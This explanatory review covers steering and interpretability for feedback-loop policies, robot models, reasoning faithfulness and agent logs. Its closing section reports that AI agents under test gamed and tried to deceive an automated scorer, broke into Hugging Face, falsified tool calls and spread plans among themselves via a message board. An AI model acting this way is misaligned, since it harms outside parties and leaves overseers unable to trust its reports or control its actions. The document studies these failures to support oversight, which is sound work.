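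Ablations can mislead in the same way. Suppose the car also has a wind gauge and subtracts its reading from the correction. In a wind of 1, the gauge contributes −1 and the memory contributes 0. If we disconnect the gauge, the car drifts 1 unit to the right, then 0.5, then 0.25, while its memory builds up the missing −1. The gauge prevents this drift after every gust, but we would miss its effect if we measured only the final offset.

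Whether the loop cancels a push depends on where the push enters. If we add b inside the memory at every step, the policy becomes

u(t) = u(t−1) − 0.5 y(t) + b

The car settles only when 0.5 y = b, so it stays 2b to the right of the middle. The policy now behaves as if its sensor read 2b too low, and it has no way to detect the error. If we add b to the memory only once, the effect halves at every step, much as the Sokoban agent returned to a better plan.

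A test of an intervention in a loop should therefore measure three things:

- The *immediate effect* is the change in the action before the environment has reacted. One can find it by querying the network twice with the same observation and hidden state, with and without the intervention.
- The *settled effect* is the difference that remains in the run, compared with an unaltered run under the same disturbances.
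- The *compensating effort* is how far the rest of the policy has moved to oppose the intervention. To find it, one switches the intervention off for a single query late in the altered run and compares the answer with the action in the unaltered run.

For the push of 0.5 on the steering, the first of these values is 0.5, the settled offset changes by 0, and the effort is −0.5. For a car without memory that steers at −0.5 y(t), the settled offset changes by about 0.33 and the effort is about −0.17, so the loop cancels a third of the push.

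The policy's effort to cancel a push matters even when the push doesn't change where the car settles. If the policy can't output a correction beyond −1.6, the pushed car still drives in the middle of its lane, but it can handle only 0.1 units of extra wind, compared with 0.6 without the push.

### Steering robots that follow instructions

A *vision-language-action model* turns camera images and an instruction in words into robot movements. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, steered such models through individual neurons. Parts of these networks calculate their output as a sum,

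output = Σ f(i) v(i)

where f(i) is the activation of neuron i and v(i) is a fixed list of numbers. One can work out which words v(i) would make more likely if the network were producing text. Häon and colleagues selected neurons with words related to a concept such as "slow" and held their activations at a constant value.

In simulation, movements were on average 28 per cent larger when steered with the neurons for "fast" than with those for "slow". On a physical robot arm, steering with the neurons for "low" and "slow" changed the movements, but steering with those for "high" and "fast" gave results similar to no steering.

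The speed test on the physical arm measured only an immediate effect. At each step, the computer calculated the steered actions, but the arm carried out the unsteered one. This allowed a fair comparison on identical images, but it can't show whether an arm that moved more slowly would have kept doing so. In the height test, the arm did carry out the steered actions.

A constant value takes no account of how strongly the network already represents a concept. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, instead read the concept with a linear probe at each step. If the reading z is below the bottom of a target range, z(min), they add

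[ z(min) − z ] w / ‖w‖²

to the activations, which is the smallest change that brings the reading into the range. They point out that this guarantees only the reading and not what the robot does, so they also let the robot act. The table shows how often it did what they wanted, with Häon and colleagues' method as the constant steering.

| Preferred behaviour | Unsteered | Reworded instruction | Constant steering | Steering by probe |
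|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a bottle by its base (simulated) | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Grasp a mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Choose a banana, not a fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Choose a glass bowl, not plastic, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

The last three tasks used a physical robot, with 50 runs per method. This is good evidence that the effect lasts through the loop, at least for choices of this kind. Once a robot has picked up the banana, its later observations are unlikely to make it go back for the fork, whereas a robot moving too high or too fast can correct itself at every step.

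Steering doesn't always change which object a robot approaches. In a demonstration in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), steering towards or away from a mug altered the robot's path and pace, but the robot still went to the mug it would have approached first without steering. The paper describes its experiments as mainly a proof of concept.

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) replaced far more of the computation by recording a policy's activations during one task and inserting them, step by step, while the policy performed another. The model π0.5 followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6 per cent of 1,968 simulated episodes, and two other models did so about 52 and 57 per cent of the time. After recording on a physical arm, the researchers moved an object 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 runs, the arm still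 followed the recorded positions, and its hand closed on empty air unless another block was there.

Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy's movements are tied to fixed positions in the workspace. Inserting recorded activations is weak evidence for this on its own, because it largely opens the feedback loop. At every step of their simulated tests, they overwrote two late layers of the part that generates actions, so the current camera image had little influence on the movement. Even a policy that had found the object by sight during the recording would then reach for the object's old position. Their example of an unaltered policy is more convincing, because it missed a basket they had moved by 5 centimetres.

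They give another reason not to rely on probes alone. All five language-driven models they tested encoded the instruction, but in four of them it had less influence than the image when the scene alone made the goal clear.

### Adjusting the steering by feedback

Constant steering continues at the same strength even when it gets in the way. In an example from Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, a robot that should put a mug in a microwave lifts it so high that it hits the top. Their method, CTRL-STEER, measures the arm's height or speed c(t) during the run and compares it with a target c*:

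e(t) = c* − c(t)

α(t) = K_P e(t) + K_I Σ e + K_D [ e(t) − e(t−1) ]

The sum covers the errors so far, and the method holds ten selected neurons at the value α(t). This is a PID controller, a standard control engineering tool that responds to the present error, the accumulated error and the change in the error. The three gains are 4, 0.5 and 1, and α stays between 0 and 20. The targets are twice the arm's starting height and a speed of 30 centimetres per second.

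A second version replaces the formula with a small network, which Babu and colleagues trained separately for each task by reinforcement learning. The reward combines the height or speed with success at the task.

They tested both versions on OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model, using four groups of simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, such as placing objects and carrying out long sequences of steps. The table gives averages over the four groups.

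| Steering | Height (m) | Success, steering height | Speed (cm/s) | Success, steering speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 71.4% | 14.2 | 71.4% |
| Constant, α = 5 | 0.79 | 70.8% | 14.4 | 71.6% |
| Constant, α = 10 | 0.79 | 71.3% | 14.1 | 57.9% |
| Constant, α = 20 | 0.76 | 27.4% | 12.3 | 1.9% |
| PID | 0.79 | 71.0% | 14.3 | 72.5% |
| Learned controller | 0.79 | 73.9% | 14.2 | 76.1% |

Babu and colleagues emphasise that feedback steering, unlike strong constant steering, does not ruin the tasks. But the feedback versions left the average height and speed almost unchanged, and a method that did nothing would preserve success equally well.

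They consider average height a poor measure because the arm has to come down to grasp things, so they also measure how far and how long it stays above a threshold. Averaged over the four groups, this second measure rose by less than 2 per cent with the PID controller and not at all with the learned one. Constant steering at 10 raised it by about 6 per cent and had the same success rate as the PID controller.

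The steering may have been weak. If speed were measured in centimetres per second, a typical error would be about 16, so the first term alone would be 64 and α would stay at its limit of 20. Almost every task failed when α was held constant at 20, so the controller probably used larger units, such as metres per second, and steered far less. The method also selects neurons related to six words, including both "up" and "down", and the PID controller gives all the selected neurons the same value, so it is not obvious why this should raise the arm.

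Alternatively, the policy may have cancelled much of the steering. Distinguishing the two explanations would require the values of α during the runs and the compensating effort.

A smaller simulated test on pick-and-place tasks gave better results. The PID controller raised the average speed from 16.9 to 18.9 centimetres per second and the success rate from 40 to 46 per cent. The learned controller raised them to 21.4 centimetres per second and 49 per cent. Constant steering raised the speed to 25.2 centimetres per second, but only 15 per cent of its runs succeeded. Feedback steering can therefore change behaviour moderately without reducing task success. The learned controller's success rate may be higher partly because its training rewarded success directly.

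### From short tests to long runs and physical robots

A short test may end before the loop has cancelled an intervention. If the crosswind car's policy used a factor of 0.05 instead of 0.5, a push of 0.5 on the steering would still leave the car 0.32 units off centre after 10 steps, but only 0.003 units after 100. A researcher who ran only 10 steps would report a clear effect, even though it almost disappears by step 100.

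Changing a network's internals can have a lasting effect if it leads to an irreversible action. In Sokoban, one altered push can trap a box for the rest of the game, however well the agent plans afterwards. How long a test must run therefore depends on whether the system can correct itself, and how quickly.

The evidence from physical robots is encouraging but narrow. Häon and colleagues tested only pick-and-place tasks, with 10 runs per condition. In the blender and oven tasks, Buurmeijer and colleagues counted a run as successful once the robot had handled the object it chose, and did not test whether the robot could finish the job. Babu and colleagues allowed up to 900 steps per run in LIBERO, enough for many corrections, but worked only in simulation.

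An internal feature may also change its meaning in longer and more varied runs. Häon and colleagues found that the meaning of their neurons could shift between models, between tasks and over time, so a neuron associated with "up" might act differently elsewhere. If that neuron began to lower the arm, constant steering would lower the arm by a limited amount. A feedback controller set to raise the arm would respond to the growing error by steering harder, pushing the arm further down until α reached its limit.

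## Whether a system's stated reasons match its actions

Many newer robot and driving models write a sentence such as "The lane ahead is blocked, so I will move left" before they act. So do language-model agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools. Researchers call this text a *chain of thought*, and in a log it looks like an explanation. Unlike AXIS's explanations of other vehicles, it comes from the system that acts, and it is easier to edit than the neurons used in activation steering.

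The text in which a system states its reasons must meet two requirements to explain an action. The action must depend on the text, so that a different text would have led to a different action. This is called *mediation*. The text must also describe the situation and the plan accurately.

| Text before braking | What the braking depends on | Mediation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cyclist ahead, so brake" | The camera image alone | No | Yes |
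| "Red light, so brake" | The text | Yes | No |
| "Cyclist ahead, so brake" | The text | Yes | Yes |

Someone who compares the text with the scene and the braking can't tell the top car from the bottom one.

*Do What You Say* (2025) uses another standard for robots, whether the physical outcome of their actions matches the written plan. If a car plans to stay in its lane and steers accordingly, but a gust blows it out, that counts as a mismatch even though the steering matched the plan.

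### Checking the text against the scene and the action

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, study driving models that write three things: a description of the scene z₁, a justification z₂ and a short decision z₃, such as "yield" or "keep lane". The model then plans a path a, a series of points for the car to drive through. An ordinary model can use the camera image o at every stage:

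P(a, z | o) = P(z₁ | o) P(z₂ | z₁, o) P(z₃ | z₁, z₂, o) P(a | z₁, z₂, z₃, o)

In a *mechanistically faithful* model, each stage depends only on the one before:

P(a, z | o) = P(z₁ | o) P(z₂ | z₁) P(z₃ | z₂) P(a | z₃)

If someone changes the decision from "keep lane" to "turn right", such a model has to plan a right turn, whatever the camera shows. This definition is very strict, because a model that had written "keep lane" would have to plan the car's path from those two words, without using the image to see how the road bends.

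*Behavioural faithfulness* is easier to check because it requires only recorded texts and paths. Foutter and colleagues check five pairs for consistency: scene and description, description and justification, justification and decision, decision and path, and justification and path. They acknowledge that a model can pass all five checks while computing its path without using the text.

They also argue that every mechanistically faithful model must pass the checks. Their proof assumes that if a model generates one stage from another, the two are consistent. But if a car always turned left after writing "turn right", its actions would depend completely on its text and it would still fail the checks. The checks therefore test a separate requirement rather than a weaker form of mediation.

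Foutter and colleagues first looked at whether better driving comes with better reasoning. For 200 scenes, an annotator compared the reasoning that Alpamayo, an existing driving model, wrote before and after reinforcement learning. The planned paths often improved even where the written reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

They then trained a critic, Pinocchio, to estimate the probability c that a pair is consistent, and used it to train a driving model. The objective is to maximise the average of

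−ADE + Σ λ log c(pair)

ADE is the average distance between the planned points and those an expert drove through, the sum covers the five pairs, and λ sets the weight of each. A single contradiction lowers the sum sharply. If the critic gives all five pairs a probability of 0.9, the logarithms add up to −0.53, but if one pair drops to 0.1, they add up to −2.72.

The critic learned from labels from Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model. On 100 texts, these labels agreed with the majority of four human annotators 87 to 95 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. The table shows results on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, after training on scenes from the United States.

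| Reward in training | ADE | Description fits scene | Path fits decision | All five pairs consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 6.12 | 48.0% | 60.1% | 27.7% |
| Accurate path | 4.17 | 51.7% | 73.6% | 43.4% |
| Effect of swapping in other reasoning | 4.20 | 55.6% | 73.4% | 43.9% |
| Similarity to expert reasoning | 4.28 | 76.9% | 78.3% | 57.5% |
| Accurate path and Pinocchio | 4.32 | 69.2% | 82.5% | 61.4% |

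Training with Pinocchio gave the most consistent texts, but the path error was about 4 per cent larger than with training on paths alone. Gemini both labelled the critic's training data and judged the results, so the driving model may partly have learned to write texts that Gemini rates as consistent. The results also don't measure mediation, meaning whether the stated reasoning affects the path. Swapping in other reasoning during training comes closest to rewarding mediation, but the consistency checks can't show whether it worked.

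In a further test, Foutter and colleagues used Gemini to paint hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. They report that their model responded properly, in both text and path, 1.6 times as often as Alpamayo, which is about 5 scenes against 3. Their model's text responded to the hazard in 12 scenes and its path in 21. If the two were independent, both would respond in about 4 scenes on average, so 5 is little evidence of a link between them.

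Foutter and colleagues call this a direct test of causality, but a cyclist painted into the image can affect the planned path either directly or through the text. Separating the two effects would require adding the cyclist to the text without changing the image. They also tested only planned paths, not cars driving them, and name closed-loop simulation as an important next step.

### Cutting the reasoning short

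Tests of mediation keep the observation fixed and change the text. *Fast ECoT* (2025) does this for a robot that reasons in N steps. It forces the robot to choose an action A(i) after only the first i steps and measures how far this is from the action A that follows the full reasoning:

distance(i) = ‖ A(i) − A ‖₁

A large distance suggests that the remaining steps mattered. With no reasoning, the distance was notably small, so the robot's action was close to the one it chose after full reasoning. *Fast ECoT* suggests that this is because the robot's model was built on OpenVLA, which had learned to act without reasoning. Distances were also generally smaller when the robot acted while its text was still being updated, probably because the text then described an earlier moment.

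A large distance can also be misleading, because a model that has always reasoned before acting may behave strangely when its reasoning stops halfway, whatever the missing half would have contained. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) measured this effect in a language model that follows a conversation between several people and decides whether to speak or stay silent. Without any reasoning, the model spoke in 98.9 per cent of the moments when it should have stayed silent, compared with 23.2 per cent with reasoning.

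They compared the model's decision after its full reasoning with its decision under two changes:

| Change to the reasoning | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|
| Cut off halfway | 27.7% |
| Replaced with neutral filler of the same length | 40.3% |

Mendi and Bent measure how much the model's decision depends on the content of its reasoning by comparing how often it kept its original decision when given half of its real reasoning and when given filler. It kept the decision more often with the real reasoning, by a gap of 0.126. They use the gap because disrupting the reasoning pushes the model back towards always speaking, so either figure alone would overstate how much the content matters.

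They then tried to increase this dependence by reinforcement learning, with the reward

r = 1 + 0.3 dep if the decision is correct, and 0 otherwise

where dep is 1 if cutting the reasoning short would have changed the decision and 0 if not. They repeated the training three times, and also trained three models without the bonus.

| Training | Dependence gap |
|---|---|
| None | 0.126 |
| Reward for correct decisions only | 0.046, −0.070, 0.110 |
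| Reward with the bonus for dependence | 0.080, 0.110, 0.063 |

All three models trained with the bonus ended up slightly below the untrained one. Their results were more consistent than those of the models trained without it, but three runs of each are too few to show that the bonus made a difference.

Mendi and Bent think the bonus rewarded the wrong thing. It compared full reasoning with shortened reasoning and had no filler control, so a model could earn it by relying on the presence of a reasoning block, regardless of its content. They also trained a version that compared full reasoning with an empty block. That version has the same weakness, because emptying the block both removes the content and disrupts the format. They measured the dependence gap only for the version trained with shortened reasoning.

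In this experiment, accuracy rose but mediation, measured by the dependence gap, fell. The share of texts that named the right kind of reason for speaking, such as correcting a false statement, rose from 37.8 per cent in the untrained model to 47.4 per cent in a model trained with the bonus. This rise is uncertain because two people who labelled 120 of the texts agreed on only 38 per cent of them.

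Asking for reasons can also change what a system does. When the untrained model decided directly, it missed 2.6 per cent of the moments when it should have spoken, but it missed 57.9 per cent when it reasoned first. The version that made the best decisions had learned to decide directly, so it gave no reasoning to check. Turning on written reasoning to inspect a policy may therefore change the policy an engineer is trying to inspect.

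### How a wrong reason can become a cause

Mendi and Bent tested one decision at a time. In an agent that keeps its reasoning in its *context*, the material the language model reads before each step, the text also feeds back into later decisions:

text(t) = write( observation(t), context(t) )

action(t) = act( observation(t), text(t), context(t) )

context(t+1) = context(t) + observation(t) + text(t) + action(t)

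The context is then a hidden state written in words, and a sentence that had no influence on one action can influence a later one. For example, suppose an airline's software agent looks up a booking and writes "The customer has a flexible ticket", which is false. The agent would have looked up the booking even without writing this sentence. Three steps later, it reads the sentence again and cancels the ticket without checking the fee, so the customer loses money. Testing only the sentence's influence on the first action would miss this later effect.

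The crosswind car shows when such an error lasts. We can rewrite its policy so that it keeps a note n(t) of how strong the wind is and steers against it:

u(t) = −n(t)

n(t) = n(t−1) + 0.5 y(t)

This produces the same steering as before. Suppose the wind is 1 but the note in step 0 is 2. One car updates its note from its offset, and another copies the note forward.

| Step t | Offset, note updated | Note, updated | Offset, note copied | Note, copied |
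|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 2 | – | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 1.5 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 1.25 | −1 | 2 |
| 3 | −0.25 | 1.125 | −1 | 2 |
| later | tends to 0 | tends to 1 | −1 | 2 |

Both cars steer entirely by their notes. The updated note soon becomes accurate, but the copied one keeps its car one unit to the left for as long as it drives. "It steers at −2 because its note gives a wind of 2" is a faithful explanation of that car's steering, even though the note is wrong about the wind.

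To find out how a false sentence affected a run, researchers have to correct it where it first appears and let the agent continue from there with its tools. Replaying the original run is not enough.

### Explaining a run of a language-model agent

Chaduvula and colleagues distinguish a static setting, where the task is to explain a single prediction, from an agentic setting, where success or failure depends on the whole trajectory. Explaining a failure in the agentic setting means asking where the run went wrong and why the agent didn't recover.

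The static task was to decide whether a job advertisement was for an IT job. SHAP and LIME gave sensible results, with "software" counting towards IT and "accounting" against it. After slight changes to the input, the ranking of the words stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.86 for a simple word-count model and 0.61 for a neural network. As with the saliency maps of the lane-keeping networks, stability alone doesn't show that the explanations were faithful.

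The logs for the agentic setting came from two benchmarks, one with 50 airline customer-service tasks and the other with 33 web-search tasks. Another language model, GPT-5, read each log without being told the outcome and checked it for six kinds of problem. The table shows three of these checks on the airline tasks.

| Problem found in the log | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Agent lost track of the state of the task | 52.6% | 19.4% |
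| Actions didn't fit the user's goal | 63.2% | 41.9% |
| Tool used incorrectly | 31.6% | 45.2% |

Losing track of the state was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. Agents succeeded in 37.5 per cent of runs with this problem and 73.5 per cent of runs without it. Chaduvula and colleagues describe this difference of 36 percentage points as a 49 per cent reduction, which is a relative figure. They interpret this as slow failure, in which the agent's record of the task drifts away from the real bookings until the agent makes a tool call that can't be undone.

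The numbers are small, however. The percentages correspond to 10 of 19 failures and 6 of 31 successes, whereas another table in the paper gives 22 failures and 28 successes. With six checks, one difference this large could be partly due to chance. GPT-5 may also have searched more thoroughly for problems in logs that clearly ended badly. Even if agents in failing runs do lose track more often, the failure could have come first, since a tool that returns confusing errors can both make an agent lose track and prevent it from finishing.

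In the web tasks, the agent chose the wrong tool in 48.4 per cent of failed runs and in neither of the two successful ones. Chaduvula and colleagues call this a decisive error, but even if wrong tool choices were just as common in successful runs, two such runs would contain none about a quarter of the time.

To compare the two kinds of explanation, Chaduvula and colleagues reduced each airline run to six yes-or-no values, one for each check, and trained a simple model to predict success from them. SHAP, an attribution method, ranked the fit with the user's goal highest, followed by keeping track of the state and using tools correctly. This ranking shows what the simple model relied on across all the runs, but not which step ruined a particular run. They conclude that attribution can't reliably locate failures in trajectories. The experiment doesn't quite show this, because the six values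 contain no information about the order of events, so no method could have located a step from them. They didn't test attribution on the agent's individual actions.

Checks on the logs identify specific problems in individual runs. Chaduvula and colleagues recommend linking each stated intention to the tool call, result and update that followed. An auditor would then notice if an agent wrote that it had cancelled a booking when the log contained no cancellation. This makes inaccurate text easier to find, but it doesn't test mediation, which is whether the stated reasons influenced the action.

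### Inferring motives from more than a thousand logs

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) tried to find out why in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI.

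They had about 1,300 logs with the agents' unedited reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged on an improvised message board. By matching each message to the agents that wrote and read it, they could compare what an agent wrote in its reasoning with what it told other agents and what it then did. They traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the logs and estimated that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board.

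Wijk and colleagues write that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by finding out how the automated scorer worked, rather than by stealing solutions to the tasks. It had grown out of joint projects to deceive the scorer. They also note that many agents were already very confident that their tasks were impossible, so they would have had little reason to look for legitimate solutions.

This inference is stronger than one based on a single chain of thought because the reasoning, messages and actions all support it. But the investigators couldn't read all the logs themselves, since many ran to millions of tokens (pieces of words). They had to rely on AI agents to search and summarise the logs, and they describe these agents as often unreliable. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. Wijk and colleagues checked samples by hand, but found errors they had overlooked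 for some time and expect that others remain.

The logs were incomplete, and about 7 per cent contained tool calls that agents had falsified, though only in small experiments as far as the investigators could tell. Their automated search missed several falsifications, including one by the agent that started the message board. They saw little sign that the agents were inclined to manipulate their written reasoning. In this respect the reasoning is better evidence than the tool calls, but that doesn't establish that the agents' actions depended on it. Developers now also report that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to how their models reach decisions.

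A mistaken reason also seems to have affected many later steps in this case. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret codes that counted as proof of success. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could probably have submitted these codes and passed. But in their reasoning, the agents assumed that the scorer would also read their logs and reject codes obtained in the wrong way. They passed this assumption to new agents through the message board, and hundreds of agents worked on ways around a check that, as far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never implemented.

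One way to test how much the assumption mattered would be to put agents back in the same situation, correct the message about the scorer, and see whether they still attacked Hugging Face. The investigators couldn't do this with the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and restricted access to it.
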